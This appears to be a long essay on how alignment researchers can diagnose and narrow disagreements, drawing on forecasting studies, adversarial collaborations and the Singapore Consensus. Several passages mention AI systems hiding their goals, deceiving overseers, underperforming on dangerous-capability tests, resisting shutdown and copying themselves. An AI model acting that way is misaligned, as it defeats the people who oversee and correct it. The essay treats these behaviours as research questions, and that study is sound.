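A distillation is a clearer account of existing research, often by someone who did not do the original work. A good distiller can avoid the curse of knowledge by remembering what was confusing. But in Collins's study of laser builders, go-betweens who had never built the device could not teach anyone else to build it. A distiller may likewise leave out a detail that turns out to matter as much as the short wire. This risk is greatest when a distillation is about methods, because laboratory skills are harder to pass on than arguments. In the sapphire paper, Collins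 suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help others repeat the work. Researchers who train models could similarly report how many runs failed before one worked, so readers could judge how much skill the method takes.

People who are fluent in two specialities can catch mistakes that no document covers. Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its members do. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. When he and a physicist answered the same written questions, most of the specialists who compared the answers could not tell which were the physicist's. Someone fluent in both fields could tell the shutdown paper's reviewer what "stable goal" means in the paper, and tell the author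 why the phrase annoys people who train language models. Such fluency takes years to acquire, and hiring committees may not reward it. It also isn't enough for tasks that need practical skill.

Researchers can sometimes work together without closing the inferential distance between them. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared physics to "trading zones", where peoples with different languages can agree on a price without agreeing on what the goods mean. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers developed simplified languages for joint work, such as building radar in the Second World War, but continued to think differently about the physics. Similarly, the shutdown paper's author and reviewer could design a test of whether a model keeps working after an instruction to stop, and agree on how to score it. They could do this even if the author regarded the score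 as evidence about a goal and the reviewer regarded it as evidence about a habit. Such collaboration gets useful work done, but people pleased with it may forget that they never agreed on what the results mean.

### Asking the listener to restate the argument

An editor can't use any of these remedies to tell whether the reviewer's doubts come from inferential distance or disagreement. The best check is the one Soares proposed to Ngo, in which the listener restates the argument and its author says whether the restatement is right. An editor could run this check on a disputed paper in four steps.

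1. The reviewer writes down the argument in new words, including the author's reasons for each step.
2. The author accepts the restatement or says what is wrong with it.
3. They repeat this until the author accepts it.
4. The reviewer names the first step that seems doubtful and says why.

Restating the other person's view can uncover errors on either side. In their conversation, Yudkowsky described the lesson he thought Ngo was drawing from the mathematician John von Neumann, that von Neumann "couldn't have been much more deeply or generally intelligent" than a villager. Ngo corrected him, explaining that he meant heuristics and instincts for a particular subject can take someone a long way. Without the restatement, Yudkowsky would have gone on arguing against a view that Ngo did not hold.

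A reviewer with a good memory can pass the restatement check by rearranging the author's sentences. To prevent this, the editor can ask the reviewer what the argument implies about a case the paper does not discuss. An author may also reject every restatement from someone who disagrees, claiming that anyone who really understood the argument would be convinced. The editor can then send another member of the author's school both the reviewer's restatement and one written by someone who believes the argument, without saying which is which. If that colleague accepts both, the author is asking for agreement rather than understanding. The check doesn't work for tacit skills, though, since someone could have described the TEA laser's circuit perfectly and still built a laser that did not work.

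If the reviewer can't produce an acceptable restatement, the editor knows that some distance remains, but not whether the reviewer would agree once it was gone. Groups can understand each other and still disagree, as happened in the discussions studied in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025).

Suppose the shutdown paper's reviewer first writes, "The author believes that today's language models secretly have one goal." The author rejects this summary. The reviewer tries again: "The author believes that training systems on increasingly long tasks will eventually favour those with one stable goal, and proves how such systems would behave." The author accepts this version, but the reviewer still doubts that training will have this effect, because models trained on long tasks so far have learned many separate habits. The editor can now stop asking the author for a clearer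 introduction and ask them both what evidence would settle whether long tasks produce stable goals.

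## Finding out what a disagreement is about

By asking for evidence, the editor assumes that the shutdown paper's author and reviewer disagree about a fact. They may instead mean different things by "stable goal", trust different kinds of evidence, or want different things from alignment research. In that case, an experiment on long tasks would not resolve their disagreement, so it helps to find out what they disagree about before running one.

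### Words, facts, methods and aims

An editor can check for four kinds of dispute in this order:

1. Ask both people to describe the disputed case without using the disputed word. If they now agree about everything, they disagreed only about the word.
2. Ask what each expects to observe. If they predict different results from a test that both would trust, they disagree about a fact, and somebody can run the test.
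3. If they can't agree on a test, or expect the same result and draw opposite conclusions from it, ask what each would count as evidence. They probably disagree about method.
4. Ask what each would do if they agreed about all the facts. If they would still choose differently, they have different aims.

Laudan's three levels of disagreement are facts, methods and aims. Two people have to agree on what their words mean first, because they can't tell whether their predictions differ until they use the same terms for the same things.

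Suppose a model keeps working after being told to stop. The author calls this a stable goal and the reviewer calls it a habit. If both expect the model to behave the same in every new situation, they disagree only about a word and can drop the argument. If the author expects it to resist on an unrelated task too, and the reviewer expects it to stop, they disagree about a fact. If the author would ignore a negative result on the grounds that today's models are too weak for it to be informative, they disagree about method. If the reviewer would accept the whole argument but still prefer to work on products that people use now, they have different aims. One dispute can contain all four kinds of disagreement, so an editor who has cleared up the wording should still check for the other three.

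### Three meanings of "AI alignment"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, point out that the field's name, alignment, refers to a relation between two things. Anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align, and with what. Jha and colleagues find three common answers.

| Concept | What people want to align | With what | Example of a failure |
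|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a reference |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, together with their social setting | An outside standard of what is good for society | A video site maximises clicks and makes its users addicted |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system optimises for | Outcomes in which people keep control | A system hides its real goal until nobody can stop it |

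The video site may be doing what its designers wanted, so it can succeed at task reliability and fail at social judiciousness. Likewise, a developer who trains a model to write inoffensive reasoning may make it appear more reliable while teaching it to hide its intentions.

Jha and colleagues' most useful example is hallucination, in which a language model states invented facts. People who worry about social harms fear a model's incompetence, and they want less hallucination because readers spread misinformation when they repeat false claims. People who worry about a takeover fear a competent model with bad goals, so they may have mixed feelings about reducing hallucination. A model that makes fewer mistakes about the world is more competent, and it may also understand its own situation better, including whether somebody is testing it. A model with bad goals could use that knowledge to deceive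 the people overseeing it, or to do badly on purpose when they test it for dangerous abilities. Some researchers therefore want specific countermeasures in place before they welcome the improvement.

Suppose two researchers argue about whether a method that halves hallucinations "improves alignment". If they avoid the word "alignment", one says that the model will make fewer false statements, and the other says that it will be better at deceiving people. Both could be right. The factual question is how much the method adds to a model's ability to deceive. Jha and colleagues have no measurements of this and raise it as a question for future research. The two researchers also have to decide whether a result from today's models applies to much stronger ones, which is a question of method. Even if they agree on both questions, they may still disagree about how much misinformation to accept now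 in return for a slightly lower risk of takeover. Only this last disagreement is about aims, and they would not have reached it by arguing about "alignment".

### Keeping policy apart from scientific scope

Jha and colleagues also ask researchers not to confuse a policy goal with a scientific subject. Some people say AI safety should concentrate on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more work and decisions. This describes a state of society to avoid, but it doesn't specify which property of a model a researcher should measure or change.

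Researchers who share a policy goal can do opposite technical work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. One researcher who fears gradual disempowerment might train models to contradict users who are wrong, so that people's beliefs stay accurate. Another with the same fear might think that a company whose models overrule people's beliefs has too much power, and train models to accept the user's view. An editor should therefore ask which property of the model each paper is about, and leave the choice of policy goal to its author.

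They also recommend that conferences set up separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, and cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence that safety and ethics researchers form fairly separate communities. With separate pools, the editor would send the shutdown paper to people who work on agent foundations. These reviewers would understand its concepts, but they would probably share its main assumption too, and nobody would ask whether trained models have stable goals. It seems better to take one reviewer from each pool, and to ask the outsider only whether the paper states its assumptions fairly.

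### Do the aims mostly fit together?

Jha and colleagues take seriously the objection that the three aims seldom conflict in practice. They agree that filtering harmful material out of a model's training data could reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover without making the model much less reliable. Tests by outside evaluators could serve all three aims. But they reply that evaluators test for very different things, so an official may pay for a test that doesn't address their concern. One who worries about discrimination, for example, might end up funding a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They also think that anyone who claims the aims broadly fit together has to argue for it, and they have found no such argument in print.

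The reply's two examples don't show that the aims conflict. An official who buys the wrong test has wasted money, but a larger budget would pay for both tests, so the two aims are still compatible. Hallucination would be a real conflict if reducing it made models much better at deception, but nobody has measured whether it does. Neither side can justify its claim about whether the aims "mostly" fit together until somebody lists the common ways of changing a model and estimates the effect of each one on all three aims.

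Some changes help one of the three aims and hurt another, but Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that no single idea of alignment could include all three. One ideal can include aims that compete. A good car is both safe and economical, even though extra steel makes it safer and increases its fuel use.

They also argue that disputes about which aim matters most can't be purely about values, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who work on something else must think it implausible. That is true of some people, but others could put the chance at 5% and still work on bias because it is already hurting people, because they are good at that kind of work, or because others are already working on takeovers. An editor or funder can ask what the person would work on if the chance were 20%. If the person would switch to working on takeovers, their disagreement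 with takeover researchers is about how likely a takeover is, which is a question of fact.

### Where arguments about AI risk divide

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at which kinds of dispute are common. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, sorting each guest's premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for premises that could not both be true. They call such a clash a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

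The more often speakers mention present facts, the more clashes over them we would expect, so Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the root clashes with its share of all premises.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of root clashes | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of root clashes | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
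| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk were about causes or the future. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

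Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions than in the other two, although there were too few conclusions to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, says they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measured reductions, but he prefers real human contact and doubts that comfort from a machine can replace it, so more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement.

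Koçak and colleagues suggest handling each type of disagreement differently. Forecasts can change as evidence comes in, and experiments can narrow disputes about causes. People who define a word differently need a translation, and people with different values may have to negotiate.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the record of what the speakers said, but less so about the comparisons, because most of the paired speakers had never talked to each other and might have resolved some disagreements in a few minutes. The speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. A more serious problem for an editor is that none of the five types covers disagreements about method. If one guest trusts a long theoretical argument and another trusts only historical precedent,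 the models have to classify the disagreement as one about facts, causes or something else, so disputes about method could be common in these data without being identified.

### How to find a crux

If a dispute is about causes or forecasts, the next step is to find a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's view. "Does AI pose a risk?" is no use as a crux, because it is the dispute itself. A good one is narrower and somebody can answer it soon. Two people can look for one as follows:

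1. Each writes down a probability for the disputed claim and the main reasons for it.
2. Each goes through the reasons and asks, "If this turned out to be wrong, would I change my mind?" Many reasons fail this test, since people often add them after they have reached a conclusion.
3. They compare what is left and choose a question that matters to both of them.
4. They word it so that a third person could decide the answer by a fixed date.
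5. Each writes down the chance of a "yes", and the probability they would give the original claim after a "yes" and after a "no".

In an adversarial collaboration, two opponents design a study together. They first summarise each other's views fairly, then agree on which results would count against each view. Often a neutral person settles disputes about the design. The opponents register the plan before they collect data, and they promise to publish the results whatever they show.

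### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report what happened when people with very different views searched for cruxes about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the project in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

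Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Over eight weeks they argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

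The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which left about four-fifths of the gap. But three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as the reason, which they could have learned about without taking part.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain this very well. At the end, members of each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments that side had made. But the other side didn't have to approve the lists, so this was an easier test than the restatement check an editor can run on a disputed paper. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

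The definition of catastrophe explains a little more of the disagreement. When the question was whether AI would kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% for sceptics and 32% for concerned participants, closer together in relative terms but still far apart. Much of the dispute was about timing. Over the next thousand years and for a wider range of disasters, the medians were 30% and 40%. Both groups also expected AI to outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

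### Measuring how good a crux is

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions on which participants spent about an hour. Nearly all the questions had a deadline of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions with two measures.

The value of information is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let *p* be the person's present probability of catastrophe, *c* the chance of a "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the probabilities the person would hold after a "yes" and a "no". The size of a change from *p* to a new probability *q* is

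D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of information is the average size of the two possible changes, weighted by their chances:

*c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

Rosenberg's team chose logarithms because many participants moved between very small probabilities, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The second change still counts about nine times as much as the first under this formula, but it would count 900 times as much with squared differences. In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a "yes" on the crux at 35%. A "yes" would move her to 28% and a "no" to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question is worth 0.0045 to her. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2%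 of the maximum. By this standard, the median concerned participant's best question was worth about 5%, and the median sceptic's about 10%.

A question's value of discrimination is how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. The two usually disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so Rosenberg's team use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because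 Yael would become much more worried and Blake's estimate would hardly move. A "no" would narrow it to 19.2 points. Using a compromise estimate of about 22% for the chance of a "yes", Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 1.2 points smaller than the original.

The printed figures actually give a slightly smaller reduction:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The gap would therefore shrink by about 1.0 point. The report's figure of 1.2 comes from applying 5.35%, the improvement on the logarithmic scale, to a gap measured in percentage points. Either way, one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks would probably leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

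### Whose odds?

An invented case makes it clear why so little convergence is normal, and why the compromise odds can mislead. A concerned person gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a crux a 30% chance of a "yes", after which she would move to 35%. She can't choose freely what to believe after a "no", because her two possible future views have to average out to her present one:

(20 − 0.3 × 35) / 0.7 ≈ 13.57

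Her estimate would therefore fall to about 13.6%. She can expect the answer to change her estimate, but not to raise or lower it on average. If she expected it to rise on average, she should raise it now, before anyone answers the question.

A sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and puts the chance of a "yes" on the crux question at 5%. He would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 0.6% after a "yes" and lower it to about 0.09% after a "no". He and the person he disagrees with are now 19.88 percentage points apart on catastrophe.

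By the concerned person's odds, her own view will stay at 20% on average. The sceptic's will rise to

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.095 ≈ 0.25%

so she expects the gap to shrink by only about 0.1 points. By the sceptic's odds, his own view will stay at 0.12% on average. Hers will fall to

0.05 × 35 + 0.95 × 13.57 ≈ 14.6%

so he expects the gap to shrink by about 5.4 points. Each of them thinks that the other will do all the moving. The Institute's compromise gives a "yes" a chance of about 13% and predicts a reduction of 3.7 points, a forecast that neither of them believes.

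The sceptic's low starting point also limits how much he can expect to learn. Someone who is at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic in the study would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR had reported the dangerous abilities. He gave such a report only a 1% chance, so the question had little value on average, even though a positive answer would have changed his estimate a lot.

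These calculations assume that people can predict how new evidence would change their views, and they may not be able to. One question was whether AIs would kill growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was lower than the group's initial estimate. Concerned participants also said that most new policies would hardly affect their views, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention.

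AI's progress in mathematics since 2023 has surprised both the concerned participants and the sceptics, but it does little to settle their dispute. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved famous ones. Yet by the participants' own estimates, this would have moved the concerned group's risk estimate only to 20% and the sceptics' to 0.12%. Short-term forecasts haven't favoured either side so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers an earlier project with 169 participants, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

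### A dispute about method underneath

The most informative questions in the 2023 study suggest that the two groups disagree about evidence, because each would follow people who reason the way its own members do. For the concerned group, the best question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to at least 5%.

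The two groups also disagreed about how much a theoretical solution to alignment would reduce the risk. Both gave a 5% chance that there would be one that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's estimate of the risk to 2% and leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged. Sceptics tended to say that long arguments about the future usually fail somewhere and that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants answered that past cases are a poor guide to something unprecedented.

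Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that we can't know this without checking whether concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may just be attached to the conclusion. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, because history supports the opposite prediction. The Institute lists the question for further research. So far, there is good evidence that the groups weigh arguments about AI differently, but little evidence about why.

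A list of cruxes is also of limited use in a dispute like this. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* credits the study for its cruxes but objects that they don't help a reader improve a model of how the world works. A probability shows that Blake would hardly react to METR's findings, but we need his reasons to decide whether he is right.

### What happens when opponents run the experiment

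Laboratory scientists can get answers sooner than forecasters, who have to wait until 2030. In 2025 *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in the back of the brain. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the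 brain when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but they didn't stay synchronised. Each theory also got some predictions right, and supporters of both kept their theories.

The outcome looks much like the Institute's, in that nobody changed their mind, but outsiders learned more from it. Anyone who defends either theory now has to explain a specific failed prediction that the theory's own supporters had approved.

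Such tests can still miss a theory's central claims. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains why. Theories in a young field often try to explain different things, so an experiment on which they all make predictions may test something peripheral to each. A theory may also need extra assumptions before it predicts anything, which Lakatos called its protective belt. Its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction and little reason to abandon the theory if it fails. Before anyone tests the stable-goals premise, the shutdown paper's author should therefore say which models are strong enough to count.

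Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in adversarial collaborations what the work was like. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. Most had found the work harder than a normal project of similar size, mainly because they had to agree on methods in advance. Yet when asked about personal conflict, they most commonly answered that there had been none. Most thought the resulting paper was better than their usual work, and nobody thought it was worse. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them with conditions such as choosing the opponent carefully.

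The 29 respondents were less sure that anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change of belief and 24% reported none, while 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, though at least a few should have if they had judged the results impartially. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough.

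All the survey responses came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one. People whose collaborations fell apart did not reply, so the survey doesn't show how often these projects fail or how unpleasant the failures are. It is more useful for practical advice. Participants recommend choosing a neutral arbiter both sides trust, writing an agreement before starting, and involving junior colleagues who have less invested in either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Some participants also found the work less confrontational than the usual exchange of a critic's published comment and the author's reply.

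One of the earliest projects on Isch's list was a success. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got opposite results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. With their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared procedures and ran new experiments together. Latham had given people a reason for the goals he assigned, while Erez had assigned them curtly. Neither had thought this difference important, but it caused much of the conflict, and they were unlikely to find it by debating theory.

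### Is it worth researchers' time?

*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on an online forum, argues for deliberate work on old disputes. It compares work within an approach to rowing, and checking the foundations of that approach to steering. Most sciences need little deliberate steering, because scientists who keep experimenting eventually find that one theory predicts better. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the very capable systems that many of them worry about, and they may have to get the first one right. A method could therefore pass every test on today's models and still rest on a false assumption. The essay calls for agreement on whether a given approach would help if it succeeded, which is a smaller question than which approach is best.

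The essay also gives reasons against examining foundations. People who do this work are not developing methods in that time. A harsh critic could cause others to abandon a promising idea, especially if they defer to the critic's reputation. Methods may also be easier to judge later, when developers can try them on a powerful system before releasing it. The Institute's results are another reason for doubt. Its participants hardly persuaded one another, although they spent about 1,200 hours in total, or eight months of one person's full-time work, if the median hours are close to the averages.

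Koçak and colleagues argue that a diagnosis helps the public and policymakers even if the opponents never agree. For example, someone deciding whether to fund tests of dangerous abilities can learn from the Institute's study that both groups would take the results seriously. Researchers can also get a rough diagnosis without taking up the opponents' time. Koçak's team reached a similar conclusion about causes and forecasts from podcasts, although they could not have used this method to design the METR question.

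The time-consuming methods are worth using when a decision depends on the answer. Suppose 50 researchers spend a year, about 80,000 hours, on work that relies on a disputed premise. If a joint study that takes 1,200 hours has a 5% chance of showing in time that the premise is false, it saves 4,000 hours on average, but it saves nothing if all 50 would carry on regardless of the result. An organiser should therefore ask people what they would do differently before asking them to give up eight weeks.

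The shutdown paper needs much less than eight weeks of argument, because its author and reviewer already agree on what "stable goal" means in the theorem. Their dispute is a factual one about long tasks. They could each write down how often they expect a model trained on such tasks to carry on with an unrelated job after being told to stop halfway, and then run the test together. The journal can publish the paper now and promise to publish the joint test whoever turns out to be right.

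## Writing a statement of common ground

Suppose the shutdown paper's author and reviewer are helping to write a statement of what alignment researchers agree on. Although they could not both sign "advanced AI systems will have stable goals", they could both sign "researchers should find out whether training on long tasks produces stable goals", because it raises a question without answering it. Recent statements about AI safety contain many sentences like the second, and readers can easily mistake them for answers.

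### What the organisers decide

Organisers influence a statement before anyone argues about its wording, starting with the invitations. Suppose 30% of a field doubts a premise, and doubters are half as likely as believers to receive an invitation and half as likely to accept one. Doubters will then make up about 10% of the room:

(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) ≈ 0.097

Whoever writes the first draft largely decides what the others will discuss, since it is easier to correct a sentence than to notice a missing topic. Organisers can compile the draft from existing documents, which is quick and keeps one person's opinions from dominating, but the draft will probably have the same gaps as those documents. Organisers also decide what to leave out. Omitting regulation, for example, lets officials who disagree about it sign, though some readers will conclude that the signers thought regulation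 unimportant.

The organisers then need a rule for deciding when people have agreed. Requiring unanimity gives everyone a veto. If each of 100 participants independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Drafters therefore tend to weaken sentences until the last objector gives in. The International Organization for Standardization instead asks for general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group of stakeholders. A lone objector can't block a text under this rule, but somebody, usually the chair, has to judge which objections are substantial.

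Finally, the drafters decide how to report dissent. They can omit it, mention that "some disagree", or print the objection with its reasons and the number of people who hold it. Readers need the reasons to judge the objection, and the number to tell whether it comes from one person or half the field.

### Climate reports, medical conferences and Delphi rounds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has one of the most elaborate procedures. Scientists write chapters that assess published research, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve a summary line by line in a meeting where the scientists can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. If the delegates can't agree, the rules require an explanation of the differing views. Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved, but they can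 use the meeting to soften lines they dislike.

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding and how far experts agree about it, then state their confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. These terms let readers follow how the panel's conclusion about human influence on the climate strengthened. In 1995 the panel reported only a "discernible human influence". In 2001 it judged that people had likely caused most of the recent warming, and it raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

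The US National Institutes of Health had outsiders write the statements at the medical consensus conferences it ran from 1977 to 2013. Organisers chose a panel of about a dozen people who had taken no public position on the question. Specialists presented evidence for a day or two, and the panel then wrote its statement almost immediately, often overnight. The panellists had no research of their own to defend, but they had very little time to write.

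In January 1997, a conference panel concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending regular mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. This did not settle the question. The Senate then voted 98–0 for a resolution in favour of screening, and within about two months the National Cancer Advisory Board recommended it. Both sides had much the same trial evidence. Much of the dispute was about how many false alarms and needless biopsies are acceptable to prevent one death, and a panel chosen for its neutrality about the evidence had no special authority on that.

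In a Delphi study, participants answer the questions alone, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and participants revise their answers over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth. Anonymity protects people from pressure to agree with senior colleagues, but the majority view can still influence them. In an experiment in the 1970s, participants moved their answers towards a false average that the organisers had given them.

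Delphi studies work well for choosing terms because a term becomes standard when people agree to use it, whereas a forecast can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop and colleagues (2017) used a Delphi study to choose a name for children's persistent, unexplained language problems, which had different names in different professions. Nearly sixty experts took part, and at least 78% of them agreed on 19 of 21 statements. They settled on "developmental language disorder", which is now in wide use.

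### How researchers wrote the Singapore Consensus

The best-known attempt to write down common ground in AI safety is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. According to Song, Xue and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a committee of eight drafted the first edition from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to all participants in a conference of over 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and revised it after several rounds of written and spoken comments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), posted twelve days after the meeting, describes the consensus as a living document that is still open to views.

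Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition in much the same way. They updated the first edition, met with more than 100 participants from 13 countries in May 2026 and published the result in July. The steering committee kept all eight original members and grew to 14.

Both groups say they aimed for "points of broad consensus", but neither describes a vote, threshold or list of objections in its account of the process, so a reader can't tell whether everyone supported a given sentence or only a comfortable majority did. The choice of drafters also matters, because some of their own ideas are in the text. Max Tegmark, a committee member, helped write a plan for measuring the reliability of AI oversight that the 2025 edition calls promising. The 2026 edition suggests using AI systems that don't act on their own to check those that do, and cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio,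 another member. Both ideas may deserve their place, and leading researchers could hardly avoid citing themselves.

Both editions exclude policy research, which probably made it easier for competitors to take part. The 2026 contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. The authors argue that rivals lose little by sharing some safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. Yet the second edition comes close to policy in several places. A new guide sorts the research by policy area. In the conclusion, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues ask policymakers to set up reporting by AI developers and argue that a race between global powers is in no nation's interest. The exclusion seems to apply to particular laws rather than to policy in general.

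They handle terms more cautiously. They note under the glossary that its definitions apply only to this document. "Alignment", for instance, means making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The current emphasis is on behaviour because, they say, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The shutdown paper's author and reviewer could both accept this glossary, because it doesn't presuppose stable goals or require either of them to give up a preferred meaning.

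### What the contributors agree on

The contributors agree mainly that certain problems need work. The table gives four examples from the 2026 edition and what the contributors leave open about each.

| Problem that needs work | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Testing models that can tell when they are being tested | How reliably future models will recognise a well-designed test |
| Checking the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems | Whether such supervision will work for systems far beyond human ability |
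| Making openly released models hard to retrain for harmful uses | Which harmful abilities developers can prevent by filtering the training data |
| Assessing the risk that people lose control of AI | How likely this is |

In their conclusion, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. Contributors largely agree on what belongs on the list but not on its order. This fits the finding by Baig and colleagues that safety researchers hardly agree on which of two proposals is better. A funder who can afford everything on the list can use it as it stands, but one who can afford only a quarter of it still has to decide which objectives to put first, which is where the contributors disagreed.

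Several changes between the editions responded to events. In 2025, preparing society for AI failures was a short part of the chapter on control. In 2026, it became one of the four main areas because the authors thought growing misuse had shown the limits of prevention. They also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

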